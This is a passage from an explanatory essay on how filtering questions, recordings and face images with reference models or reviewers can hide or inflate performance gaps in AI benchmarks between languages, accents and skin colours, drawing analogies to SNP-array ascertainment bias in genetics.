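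Gaps between languages could disappear in the same way. Suppose that every model in the pool scores 15 points lower in Bengali than in English. The Bengali questions then add nothing to the prediction, and a builder who wants to rank models with fewer questions could leave them out and estimate each Bengali score by subtracting 15 points from the English one. The estimate would be badly wrong for a model trained mainly on Bengali, the kind of model for which a separate Bengali score would be most useful.

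Choosing questions at random avoids this problem but gives less precise results. With 100 random questions and a true score of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points. A carefully chosen set of 100 can have a much smaller error for models like those in the pool, but for other models the error may be larger than 4.6 points, and researchers can't detect this from the pool's results.

### Screening for faulty questions

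Builders also use discrimination to find mistakes, such as wrong answer keys. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this with nine benchmarks in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's average score captures everything the benchmark measures about it. If so, every sound question should correlate positively with the others and with the total, so a question with low or negative correlations is suspicious.

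Truong and colleagues gave the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark to people with relevant expertise, who found that up to 84% were flawed. In one GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Correcting such errors can greatly change a model's rank. They cite an earlier revision of GSM8K that moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest.

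One of the nine benchmarks was ThaiExam, which consists of Thai school and investment exams. A native speaker found errors that outsiders could easily have missed. In one question, text-recognition software had apparently misread a Thai seven as a three, which removed the correct answer. Other questions relied on Thai cultural norms and had no single correct answer.

As in tryouts of human exams, screening can also make a sound question look faulty because it suits only a minority of test takers. Suppose 40 models take a Thai exam, and only five small models trained mainly on Thai text correctly answer a question about a local festival. Most of the other 35 have higher total scores because they are better at mathematics. Correct answers to the festival question will therefore correlate negatively with total score, as they would if the answer key were wrong. If a builder deleted such questions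 automatically, the test would lose the content on which the Thai models do better.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that sound questions can have negative correlations when a test measures several abilities. A person reviews each flagged question, which reduces the risk of discarding sound ones. The method works better with more varied models, and they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They had 40 for ThaiExam and 90 for GSM8K, so this kind of screening may be less reliable for languages in which fewer models have been tested.

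### Belebele

Belebele tests reading comprehension with 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages. It has 122 language variants, which cover 115 languages, some in more than one script. Like a genotyping array, it has a two-stage design. Its builders chose the questions in English and then used the same questions in every other language.

Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2024) wanted the questions in *The BELEBELE Benchmark* to separate models by how well they understand language. Their writers produced the questions in English over five rounds, with feedback after each. People then translated the questions and answers, and others proofread them. The passages came from FLORES, the translation test described earlier, and had already been translated from English.

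The screening took place entirely in English. It was meant mainly to remove questions that a reader could answer with a shortcut, such as picking the option that shares the most words with the passage. The final round removed about 20% of the questions. Bandarkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used which words occurred but not their order. It answered 28% of the final 900 questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The corresponding figure for an older reading test was 44%.

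Belebele's reference panel consisted of the English writers and word-matching checks. Bandarkar and colleagues did not select questions based on how a pool of language models answered them, so the benchmark's inclusion rule is less direct than one based on pass rates.

It could still shift the gap in either direction. Word matching works less well in languages like Finnish and Turkish, where a word's ending changes with its role in the sentence. The shortcuts that the builders removed may therefore have helped models more in English, in which case removing them would narrow the gap. But a translator may also use the same word twice where the English text had two different ones, which would create a shortcut that the English checks could not detect and make the translated question easier.

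Bandarkar and colleagues did not measure how the screening affected gaps between languages. That would require translating a sample of the rejected questions and testing models on them as well.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much the final checks could have changed the gap between languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models tested at the time, scored 87.7% in English and 43.6% in Bengali, a gap of 44 points. Suppose the checks removed 20% of candidate questions, and that in English these were at least as easy as the ones kept. If the model had got every rejected question right in English but only guessed in Bengali, the gap on the full pool would have been 50 points. If it had instead scored the same on the rejected questions as on the kept ones in English, but got them all right in Bengali, the gap would have been 33 points.

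Even these extreme cases leave a large gap, so the checks cannot explain why the model was so much weaker in Bengali. They could matter much more for current models, whose scores in two languages sometimes differ by only one or two points, as in some of Anthropic's recent figures on another translated test. A selection effect of the same size could hide such a gap or account for all of it. The estimate also leaves out the earlier rounds of feedback, which influenced what the writers asked and left no list of rejected questions to count.

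## Speech and face data accepted by a reference system or reviewer

Belebele has the same 900 questions in every language, so its builders could translate a rejected question to find out what the test had lost by excluding it. Speech and face benchmarks have no shared items like these, and an existing speech recogniser, a face detector or a human reviewer often decides which of each group's recordings or photographs to accept. If more of one group's difficult examples are rejected, the benchmark will overstate how well AI systems work for that group.

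The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate. It is the number of words that a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Removing hard recordings lowers this rate, which improves the result.

### How LibriSpeech chose its clean speakers

LibriSpeech, a standard test since 2015, contains about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks from LibriVox, where volunteers read out-of-copyright books. In *Librispeech*, Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) describe how they sorted the readers. They trained a recogniser on people reading aloud from the Wall Street Journal, ran it on the audiobooks and compared its output with the text of each book. They then ranked the readers by word error rate and split the list roughly in the middle, calling the half with fewer errors "clean" and the rest "other".

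Test-clean has 20 women and 20 men drawn at random from the clean half. The readers for test-other came from the third quarter of a list ordered from easiest to hardest. *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025) still uses the pair as an easy and a hard test. But neither test includes the readers with the most transcription errors. Even if "third quarter" refers only to the "other" half, the hardest eighth of all readers could not be chosen for either test.

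The ranking selected readers partly by accent. Panayotov and colleagues wanted the clean training data to have, on average, better recordings and accents closer to US English. Test-clean comes from the same half of the readers. A reader with an Indian accent could still qualify, but only if the Wall Street Journal recogniser transcribed that reader's speech accurately.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 readers have US accents and 100 have Indian accents, and that the clean half contains 495 US readers and 5 Indian readers. A random draw of 40 from all the readers would include four Indian readers on average. A draw of 40 from the clean half would usually include none, and any it did include would be among the five Indian readers the recogniser transcribed most accurately.

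Indian readers were probably scarce even before the ranking. *English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System* (2021) cites a LibriVox wiki that lists 48 readers from the US and Canada and 26 from the UK, but only one or two from countries such as India or the Philippines.

The 2015 ranking also predicts which readers are hard for later systems. For *The People's Speech* (2021), researchers trained a different kind of model on 20,000 hours of other recordings. Its word error rate was 10.0% on test-clean and 26.9% on test-other, although the difference may reflect recording quality as much as accent.

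### Volunteers' votes and automatic checks

Common Voice, a project started by Mozilla, relies on human reviewers. Contributors record themselves reading sentences from a screen, and others listen and vote on whether the recording matches the sentence. Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Common Voice* that two up-votes make a clip valid and two down-votes make it invalid, so no clip needs more than three listeners. Only valid clips enter the official training and test sets. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026), a study of the project's Pashto recordings, shows that this is still the case.

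Listeners who are unfamiliar with an accent may vote against a sentence that the speaker read correctly. If each listener makes this mistake with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that a correct clip is rejected is

e²(3 − 2e)

If the chance e that a volunteer misjudges a correct clip is 5% for one accent and 20% for another, the volunteers together reject 0.7% of correct clips in the first accent and 10.4% in the second. Speakers with the second accent therefore lose about 14 times as large a share of their correct clips, although each volunteer is only four times as likely to misjudge them.

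That calculation follows from the voting rule and does not show how often listeners make such mistakes. The project publishes the votes along with any accent the speaker declared, so researchers could count rejections by accent. Race is harder to study because, as *Language technology practitioners as language managers* pointed out in 2022, Common Voice did not record it or offer African American English as an accent. The overall totals don't give a rejection rate either. By June 2019, volunteers had validated 780 of 1,087 hours of English, but the remainder included clips still waiting for votes.

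Many large speech collections use a recogniser to check transcripts. Software first matches each stretch of audio to part of a transcript. The recogniser then transcribes the audio independently, and the builder drops the stretch if the two texts differ too much. This removes wrong transcripts, but also correct transcripts of speech that the recogniser cannot transcribe accurately.

The amount of good speech lost depends on the threshold. The training data for the People's Speech model included only audio where a recogniser's output differed from the transcript by no more than 20%, counted in characters. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), from Meta, describes a much looser filter, with word error rate limits between 150% and 250%. Error rates can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. If someone says only "yes" and the system writes "yes it is", the rate is 200%. Meta's limits mostly remove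 audio paired with the wrong text, while a 20% limit can also remove recordings of people with strong accents.

### How uneven rejection shrinks a gap

A hypothetical checker rejects the hardest 5% of group A's recordings and the hardest 25% of group B's. The table gives invented word error rates for a new system.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted recordings | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
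| Rejected recordings | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
| All recordings | 7% | 18% | 11 points |

The benchmark shows a gap of 4 points instead of 11, so almost two thirds of it has disappeared. In each group, the filter lowers the average error rate by

r(H − E)

Here r is the share of recordings rejected, H is their error rate and E is the error rate on accepted recordings. The reduction is 2 points for A and 9 points for B, so the gap shrinks by 7 points. Carry-over, the β in the earlier formula S(1−β), does not apply because each group loses its own recordings.

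Rejecting the same share of each group would not necessarily preserve the gap. If B's rejected recordings were much harder than its accepted ones, and A's were only slightly harder, B's error rate would still fall more than A's.

Some rejections are correct. Suppose that 5% of each group's recordings have the wrong transcript and that the checker rejects them all. A's filtered error rate of 5% is then correct. But the checker has also rejected another 20% of B's recordings, whose transcripts were correct, and restoring them would raise B's error rate to 16.6%. The true gap would be 11.6 points, slightly more than with no filter.

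### Missing people and uncounted failures

A benchmark can also mislead if it includes too few people from a group. If those people are typical of the group, the measured gap is imprecise but not biased. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that a study needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point gap reliably when individual speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Collecting more recordings from the same few speakers helps only a little.

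Another problem arises when a benchmark contains the difficult items but the score leaves out those the system fails to process. For example, a face recognition system might fail to process 20 of 100 photographs and correctly match 72 of the other 80. Its accuracy is 90% if the tester ignores the failures and 72% if the tester counts them as errors.

Ascertainment bias on items occurs when a filter admits only a group's easiest examples. Recruiting ten times as many speakers would not help if the same filter checked their recordings, because it would only make a biased estimate of the gap between groups more precise. Counting every failure would not help either, because the filter would already have removed the hardest recordings from the test.

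### Measured rejection rates

Rejection rates by accent are hard to find, but Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, give figures for comparing languages. To check synthetic recordings of exam questions, they ran two speech recognisers on each clip and used the lower of the two error rates. The table shows what share of clips would fail under three possible rules.

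| Reject if the word error rate is | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 9.3% | 32.4% | 31.2% |
| Above 20% | 1.5% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Above 60% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Human raters then listened to about 100 clips per language that had at least one recognition error. They judged 75–86% of these clips fully correct and 6–8% incorrect. The sample overrepresented clips with high error rates, so the share of incorrect clips among all clips with errors is probably even lower. Wei and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to mistakes by the recognisers and to words that sound alike.

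An automatic rule that allowed no errors would therefore have removed about a third of the Chinese and Korean clips, most of them good. The differences are between languages rather than accents, but they show that a recogniser can reject good speech at very unequal rates.

### Recent accent gaps and their test sets

Large gaps remain in recent tests of accented English. *Connecting the Dots* compares 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US English. The gap narrowed reliably over time in only two of the datasets.

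These figures describe the accent with the highest average error in each dataset, not a typical accent. Some datasets had as many as 22 accents, so the worst result may partly reflect chance in which speakers or recordings were included. In the dataset of spontaneous speech, the US side of the comparison is a single recording that one of the researchers made, so the problem there is too few speakers rather than a biased filter.

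In four of the datasets, the researchers tried to find audio that did not match its text by removing any recording for which every recogniser had an error rate above 100%. This rule is lenient because a recording stays in the test if even one recogniser has an error rate of 100% or less. If the rule did remove any correctly transcribed speech, that speech probably came mostly from the accents with the highest error rates, so the true gaps would be slightly larger than reported.

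*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports an even larger difference. Two strong recognisers had error rates of about 2–3% on test-clean and about 38% on recordings from 57 Nepali speakers. The researchers warn that this compares two different datasets and does not isolate the effect of accent. Test-clean is also made up of speakers whom an earlier recogniser transcribed with relatively few errors. But even if the error rate for unselected audiobook readers were three times as high, at 6–9%, the difference would still be around 30 percentage points.

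*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports error rates 1.5 to 2 times as high for people speaking English as a second language and suggests the systems' training data is the likely cause.

Researchers who study fairness also remove recordings. Herron and colleagues analysed Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 people. They dropped speakers and recordings with error rates more than three standard deviations above average, as well as recordings with a lot of background noise. They wanted to keep a few unusual speakers from dominating the results for small groups. But they note that poorer speakers are more likely to have noisy recordings, so removing those recordings can hide a problem they face in everyday use.

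All three recognisers tested still made more errors for Black native English speakers than for any other group. Removing the worst recordings would normally shrink such a gap, so the filter probably does not explain it. In the unfiltered data, men had about twice the error rate of women, but Herron and colleagues found no consistent difference when they compared men and women of the same age group, ethnicity, first language and social background.

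Filters can also select harder examples. *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (2022) tests whether systems can detect whether two recordings come from the same person. The researchers listened to speakers from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and India, and excluded those who sounded very close to native English speakers. This is a sensible way to study noticeable accents, but it may exaggerate the performance gap between, say, all German and all British speakers.

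A benchmark may use different rules to select data from different groups. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed noisy recordings of children, but for older adults it chose recordings in which the effects of age on the voice were the dominant feature. A gap in results between the two age groups would partly reflect these choices.

The same rule can also be much stricter for one group than for another. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) took Common Voice clips in three accents and kept the 50 with the best votes in each. If one accent had 50,000 clips and another had 500, this rule would select the top 0.1% of the first and the top 10% of the second.

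### Faces that a detector could find

Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset released in 2007, includes only faces that a computer program detected. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, in the paper of the same name, ran the Viola–Jones face detector on news photographs, then removed false detections, duplicates and people they could not name. This left 13,233 images of 5,749 people. They chose this method because recognition systems often receive faces from a detector, so the test would resemble real use. They acknowledge that it left few faces seen from the side, above or below.

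By 2015 the best systems correctly accepted about 99% of matching pairs on such images, at a false acceptance rate of 1%. Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, point out that this result did not cover faces the detector had missed. They built a benchmark, IJB-A, by choosing 500 people from around the world and then searching for images and videos of them. At least five crowd workers drew boxes around the faces in each image, so the selection of faces did not depend on a detector.

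The Viola–Jones detector found only 37% of the faces in IJB-A when set to allow one false detection per ten images. A government recognition system, designed for difficult images, accepted 41% of matching pairs at a false acceptance rate of 1%. A different system reached 99% on the older images, and the two benchmarks differ in more than the detector, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the filter.

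Klare and colleagues also counted the many images that the systems could not process, often because only one eye was visible. Each of these images received the lowest possible match score. Leaving them out would have made the systems look better.

Marking faces by hand still left some selection, because people were included only if they had at least five images and one video under a licence that allowed redistribution. Of the 500 people, 284 came from Europe or North America and 41 from Africa.

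The older benchmark's bias towards frontal faces is well documented, but an effect on the gap in recognition errors between skin colours is only an inference. If the detector missed more dark-skinned faces in poor light, the benchmark would contain only the easier photographs of dark-skinned people, and the gap would look too small. Researchers could test this with IJB-A, which records skin colour and includes faces that the detector misses. For each skin colour, they could compare a recognition system's errors on the detected faces with its errors on all faces.

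### Faces chosen in other ways

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, chose people by their job. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which gave a much more even balance of skin colours than earlier benchmarks. When it tested commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Official portraits are usually well lit and taken from the front, so the gap appeared even on fairly easy images. It could be larger or smaller on everyday photographs.

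In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a much larger study of face recognition, using about 18 million government photographs of more than 8 million people. They were police mugshots and photographs from visa and immigration applications and border crossings. Many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. False matches were most common among East Asian and West and East African people, and least common among Eastern Europeans.

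How often algorithms failed to match two photographs of the same person depended more on where the images came from. On mugshots, Black and White Americans had the lowest failure rates. On lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates than others. NIST linked the difference to image quality, since police take mugshots under standardised conditions. A benchmark that accepted only photographs of mugshot quality could therefore miss a gap that travellers encounter at the border.

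## Finding and correcting the distortion

Anyone who still has the photographs or questions that a benchmark left out can test models on them to look for a hidden gap. Geneticists do the equivalent when they sequence whole genomes, and when they cannot, they have several cheaper remedies. Most of these remedies have a counterpart for benchmarks, although the match is sometimes poor.

### Scoring the rejected items

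If geneticists sequenced everyone's full genome, they wouldn't need a panel to choose which sites to compare. Smaller projects can only approximate this. Lachance and Tishkoff point out that a few full genomes still contain too few rare variants, and that cheap sequencing, which reads each position only a few times, can miss variants that occur in a single copy. Sequencing only the genes saves money, but genes vary differently from the rest of the genome.

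The equivalent for a benchmark is to keep every rejected candidate question and test models on those too. Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions, some in language A and the rest in language B.

| | Pass rate in A | Pass rate in B | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0.9 | 0.5 | 500 | 50 |
| Second kind | 0.5 | 0.9 | 500 | 250 |

The average pass rate is 0.70 in both languages, so the true gap is zero. The builder asks a reference model each question once in language A and keeps the questions it fails. A new model with the same pass rates then scores 0.57 in A and 0.83 in B on the 300 kept questions, a gap of 27 points that comes entirely from the filter.

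On the 700 rejected questions, the same model would score 0.76 in A and 0.64 in B. Weighting the two parts by size gives 0.70 in both languages again. The builder could also test a random tenth of the rejected questions and give each one ten times the weight. With 70 questions, the standard error of the corrected gap would be about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a 27-point distortion but not a small one.

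Some candidate items should be rejected because they have a wrong answer key or a garbled transcript. So builders need to record why they dropped each item and restore only the valid ones. For accented speech, someone who knows the accent has to judge which items are valid. Scoring the rejected items also cannot account for questions that nobody wrote.

### Filling in the gaps from a small complete set

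Geneticists can use imputation to estimate the missing sites instead of sequencing every animal. This works because neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together. If an animal's array results match those of a fully sequenced animal along some stretch, a program can copy the letters between the array's sites from the sequenced animal.

Geibel and colleagues tried this on 1,566 chickens from 74 populations. They first made the bias worse on purpose by keeping only SNPs from one chromosome that were common in a single population. Among populations used for discovery, the correlation between measured and true heterozygosity fell below 0.5. Filling in the missing SNPs using complete data from one chicken per population raised the correlation above 0.99.

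The method worked less well when they filled in whole genomes from the real array. The table compares it with two simpler remedies that Malomane, Reimer and colleagues tested in *Efficiency of different strategies to mitigate ascertainment bias when using SNP panels* (2018). Each figure is the slope of array heterozygosity on sequenced heterozygosity. The correct slope is 1, and a slope of 2 makes differences between populations look twice as large as they are.

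| Data | Malomane and colleagues | Geibel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Array as supplied | 2.23 | 1.94 |
| Correlated SNPs removed | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Only SNPs that vary in wild chickens | 2.77 | |
| Imputed from 74 chickens, one per population | | 1.26 |
| Imputed from 158 chickens, many from commercial lines | | 1.44 |

Using more than twice as many reference chickens gave a worse result, because the extra ones came from a few commercial lines. The program can only fill in variants that occur in the reference chickens, so an unbalanced reference set acts as a new biased panel.

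Removing correlated SNPs, known as pruning, helped much less. When two SNPs carried nearly the same information, the software that Malomane and colleagues used dropped the one with the rarer allele. This repeated, on a small scale, the selection of common variants that had caused the problem. The researchers still recommend pruning as the best of the filters they tried, since it also brought genetic distances closer to those from sequencing.

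Keeping only SNPs that vary in wild chickens raised the rank correlation with sequencing from 0.956 to 0.985. It also returned the two wild populations, which sequencing had shown to be the most diverse, to the top of the ranking. But the slope became worse, which shows that a correction can improve the ranking of populations while exaggerating the differences between them.

Benchmark builders could prune by removing near-duplicate questions. If 30 of 100 questions are versions of the same problem about US income tax, removing 29 of them reduces that problem's influence on the gap between groups. Builders should choose which version to keep at random, because always keeping the one that best separates models would add another selection effect. Pruning doesn't correct for subjects missing from the benchmark.

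They could imitate imputation by having a few models answer the whole pool and using the results to predict how other models would do on the questions they skipped. The chicken results suggest that a small, varied set of models would be better than a large set from one or two developers. The analogy is loose because neighbouring pieces of DNA are physically connected, while two questions are related only if the models that pass one tend to pass the other. A model trained mainly on Bengali may not follow that pattern.

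### Choosing the items again from another group

When no complete data exist, researchers can repeat the selection with a different reference panel and see whether the result changes. This test needs sets of markers with separate, well-documented origins, which most commercial arrays lack.

The Human Origins array, released in 2011, was designed to provide them. Patterson, Moorjani and colleagues (2012) describe its 13 sets of SNPs in *Ancient Admixture in Human History*. For each of the first 12, they took one person of known ancestry and looked for sites where that person's two copies of the genome differed. After laboratory checks, this gave 163,313 SNPs from a San person from southern Africa, 124,115 from a Yoruba person and 111,970 from a French person, with smaller sets from elsewhere. They compared the DNA with the chimpanzee genome instead of the standard human one, so that the standard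 genome's ancestry would not influence which sites were chosen.

Pugach and Stoneking (2015), in *Genome-wide insights into the genetic history of human populations*, describe what happened when researchers swapped these sets in a study of southern Africans. The first axis of the ancestry map hardly changed. It always separated speakers of Bantu languages from speakers of Khoisan languages, which use click consonants. The second axis depended on whose genome had supplied the SNPs:

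- With SNPs from the San person, it separated Khoisan-speaking groups from one another.
- With SNPs from the Yoruba person, those differences nearly vanished, and Bantu-speaking groups separated instead.
- With SNPs from the French person, it set apart the Nama, probably because they have more European or Asian ancestry than the other groups.

Anyone with only the Yoruba set could have concluded that the Khoisan-speaking groups were much alike. Pugach and Stoneking see the swap as informative as well as a warning, because each set shows different relationships.

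For benchmarks, the test is to filter the same question pool twice, once with each group as the reference, and compare the gaps. In the example above, filtering on failures in A puts B ahead by 27 points, and filtering on failures in B puts A ahead by 27. Such a reversal would be clear evidence that the filter affects the comparison. The midpoint of the two results is zero, which matches the true gap only because the two languages have equally spread pass rates and the filters are equally strong. When those conditions don't hold, the midpoint can be wrong.

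Agreement between panels is weaker evidence, because they may all miss the same variation. *Genome-Wide Analysis of the World's Sheep Breeds Reveals High Levels of Historic Mixture and Strong Recent Selection* compares family trees built from all the SNPs on an array and from four subsets of them, including subsets found with two different sequencing methods and a subset that varies in wild sheep. The trees were almost identical, but none could reveal variation that the array had missed.

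A different kind of genetic marker provides a more independent check. *Pan‐Continental Genomic Analysis of Eurasian Perch Uncovers Global Diversity Hotspots and Postglacial Recolonization Patterns* reports high diversity around the Baltic Sea, using SNPs discovered in fish from northern Europe and western Siberia. Bias towards the discovery region could have produced this pattern, but an earlier study had also found high diversity there using eight short tandem repeats, which are much less affected by this bias. For a benchmark, a similar check might be to have Bengali speakers rate a model's answers to their own questions.

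Builders can also swap the people who write the questions, as MultiLoKo did by translating local questions into English and English ones into every other language. Suppose a model gets these results:

| Questions written by | Score in English | Score in Bengali | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Bengali speakers | 65% | 62% | 3 points |

If translation in either direction lowers scores by 4 points, it widens the first gap and narrows the second. Without that effect, the gaps would be 11 and 7 points. The average is 9 points either way, because the two translation effects cancel. The average is therefore more trustworthy than either gap alone if translation lowers scores by about the same amount in both directions. Using the average also assumes that the two sets of questions matter equally, which depends on what the benchmark is for.

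### Panels that include every group, or none

Another remedy is to draw the panel from all the groups being compared, or at least from a varied set of them, as the designers of the goat array did.

A benchmark builder could do this by choosing a language at random for each question and keeping the question if the reference model fails it in that language. In the example, both kinds of question would then have a 30% chance of being kept, and the averages would stay at 0.70.

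Equal representation doesn't always work. Suppose instead that every question has a pass rate of 0.70 in A, while in B half the questions have a pass rate of 0.95 and half 0.45. The true gap is again zero. The random-language rule would leave A's score at 0.70 but lower B's to 0.60, because only B has especially easy questions to lose.

Geneticists have also tried SNP panels from outside the comparison. If a population is equally related to all the groups being studied, SNPs chosen because they vary in that population should favour none of the groups. Some researchers have used Neanderthals and Denisovans this way to compare modern humans, but Flegontov and colleagues found problems with this. Neanderthals interbred with the ancestors of people outside Africa, so they are not equally related to everyone. Researchers also often include Neanderthals or Denisovans in the comparison itself.

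Earlier work by Patterson and colleagues was more reassuring. They tested for mixing between populations with statistics that should equal zero if no mixing had occurred, and this held under all but the most extreme choices of SNPs. Flegontov and colleagues examined a more demanding use, fitting whole family trees to the sizes of such statistics. In simulations with a known history, common ways of choosing SNPs often made the true tree fail the usual test of fit.

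They also compared selection rules on real data from 12 sets of five populations. For each rule, they counted the trees that fitted the full genomes but not the chosen SNPs. The hardest set contained a Neanderthal and four African groups, one of which had much ancestry from outside Africa.

| Rule for choosing SNPs | Trees wrongly rejected in the hardest set |
|---|---|
| Standard list for ancient DNA | 7.97% |
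| Varies among Neanderthals and Denisovans | 6.90% |
| Common across a wide range of African groups | 6.93% |
| Involves only certain pairs of DNA letters | 0.00% |

Among the rules based on frequency, Flegontov and colleagues consider choosing variants common across many African groups the best practical option. That rule distorted only two of the 27 types of statistic they examined, but one of the two matters a lot in the hardest set. The rule based on pairs of letters worked in all 12 sets because it does not depend on how common a variant is in any population, so it amounts to a random draw. *9,000 years of genetic continuity in southernmost Africa demonstrated at Oakhurst rockshelter* has since used it for one of its analyses.

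Benchmark builders can likewise filter questions with models that they leave out of the final comparison. If this filter lowers the outside model's average by some amount, each group's average falls by that amount times its own carry-over. The gap then changes by

S(β_A − β_B)

Here S is the outside model's selection shift, and the two slopes measure how well its pass rates predict those in A and B. If S is −0.20 and the slopes are 0.7 for English and 0.3 for Bengali, the English pass rate falls by 14 points and the Bengali rate by 6. The gap therefore shrinks by 8 points, even though the filtering model never appears in the results.

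The slopes will probably differ if the outside model answers only in English, so leaving that model out of the results protects a ranking of models better than it protects a measured gap between languages. Even a ranking isn't fully safe, because models learn from much of the same public text and can share weaknesses with the excluded model.

The choice of questions can distort a true gap of zero in a benchmark more easily than the choice of SNPs can distort a statistic of zero in Patterson and colleagues' test. Their statistic should average zero for almost any choice of SNPs. In the example with 1,000 questions, the gap is zero only because large differences in opposite directions cancel out, and a filter can easily stop them from doing so.

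### Weighting each item by its chance of inclusion

A builder who knows how likely each question was to enter the benchmark can correct the scores without the rejected questions. In the example, a question of the first kind had a 10% chance of being kept, so each one that remains represents ten candidates. A question of the second kind had a 50% chance, so each one that remains represents two.

The 50 questions of the first kind therefore count as 500, and so do the 250 of the second. The weighted averages are

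- A: (500 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.70
- B: (500 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.9) ÷ 1,000 = 0.70

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If x is the score on an item and π is its chance of inclusion, the corrected average is

Σ(x/π) ÷ Σ(1/π)

Nielsen's correction for SNPs, described earlier, uses the same principle. A related correction brought the average heterozygosities from HapMap and Perlegen almost into line.

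The correction makes the result less precise, because a few questions carry much of the weight. By a standard approximation, the 300 weighted questions are only as informative as about 167 equally weighted ones. The chances of inclusion are also uncertain. A builder could estimate them by asking the reference model each kept question again, perhaps ten times. But if the model's true pass rate on a question is 0.9, it would get all ten right about 35% of the time, which would make the estimated chance of inclusion zero and the weight infinite.

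Weights must also vary with difficulty within each group. In the earlier speech example, a checker rejected 25% of group B's recordings, mostly the hardest ones. Giving every accepted recording from B the same extra weight would leave B's measured error rate at 9% instead of the true 18%.

Weighting cannot correct for questions that had no chance of being included. Suppose the pool has another 500 questions that the reference model always answers correctly in A. The filter removes all of them, so the weighted average on the remaining questions is still 0.70 in both A and B. Across all 1,500 candidates, the average in A is 0.80. The average in B could be as low as 0.47, if the model fails all the removed questions, or as high as 0.80, if it passes them all. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to 33 points, and the remaining questions cannot narrow this range.

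Publishing the number of candidates would at least reveal the problem. The weights add up to about 1,000, so a user who knew there had been 1,500 candidates could tell that about 500 were unrepresented. Genetics has the same limit, since no correction can recover a variant that occurs only in populations outside the panel.

### When nobody recorded the rule

Geneticists often have to work out the inclusion rule afterwards. According to Lachance and Tishkoff, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2010) did this for a commercial array with about 500,000 SNPs. They used separate sequencing data to infer how the manufacturer had probably chosen its SNPs, then adjusted the allele frequencies. Suitable sequencing data are not always available, and Malomane and colleagues cite this work when they warn that most corrections cannot be applied to every other study.

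*Modeling SNP array ascertainment with Approximate Bayesian Computation for demographic inference* instead estimates the rule and the population history together. The researchers simulated a million possible histories, each with a different discovery panel, and kept those that best matched the real data. They estimated that the array's SNPs were discovered in about 4 Yoruba, 18 European and 17 Chinese copies of the genome. But the 95% interval for the European figure ran from about 5 to 20, which covers most of the 2 to 20 range the researchers had allowed, so the data did little to narrow down that figure.

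They also estimated that Europeans and Indigenous people in Mexico began to mix about 540 years ago, which is closer to the historical date than earlier estimates were. This is weak support for the correction, because the simulations allowed only dates between 400 and 600 years ago. The estimate's interval, 413 to 600 years, covers nearly that whole range.

*Robust demographic inference from genomic and SNP data* (2013) reports a more encouraging result from fitting simulated histories to the frequencies of SNPs. Two sets of human SNPs, chosen in different ways, gave very similar estimates of African history, and both dated the split between the Yoruba and the San to more than 110,000 years ago. Comparing the corrected results from the two sets is a panel-swap test, which is harder to pass by accident than a comparison with one expected date.

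Benchmark users have less information. If a reference model scores below chance, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on Ovcharov's legal questions, that suggests someone used it to filter the questions, but the score doesn't show how likely each question was to survive the filter. Human choices are even harder to reconstruct, because there is no record of the questions a writer never thought of.

Lachance and Tishkoff ask researchers to publish how they chose their SNPs. A benchmark's documentation could give the number of candidate and kept items in each language, the exact reference models, the number of attempts per question and the reason for each rejection. It could also state which language the builders filtered in and whether they translated the questions before or after filtering. Recording these details at the time takes almost no effort, and HapMap's incomplete records show how hard it is to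 recover such details later.

### Testing whether items work alike in every language

Psychologists who translate a questionnaire often check for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of an ability or trait have the same chance of giving a particular answer, whichever version they take. Differential item functioning (DIF) tests check whether this holds for individual items.

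*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applies the idea to translated AI benchmarks. Its researchers knew of no earlier systematic work on measurement invariance across languages for language-model benchmarks. Previous studies had mostly attributed gaps between languages to the models' training data, without checking whether the test worked the same way in each language. The researchers found that about half of the tested items in MGSM and a third of those in MMLU differed in difficulty from their English versions.

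Builders therefore cannot assume that a translated question keeps its difficulty. But these shares don't show whether the measured gap is too large or too small. If half of the flagged items are unexpectedly hard in Bengali and half unexpectedly easy, the average gap may be about right. As with the SAT, DIF tests also cannot detect a handicap that all the items share.

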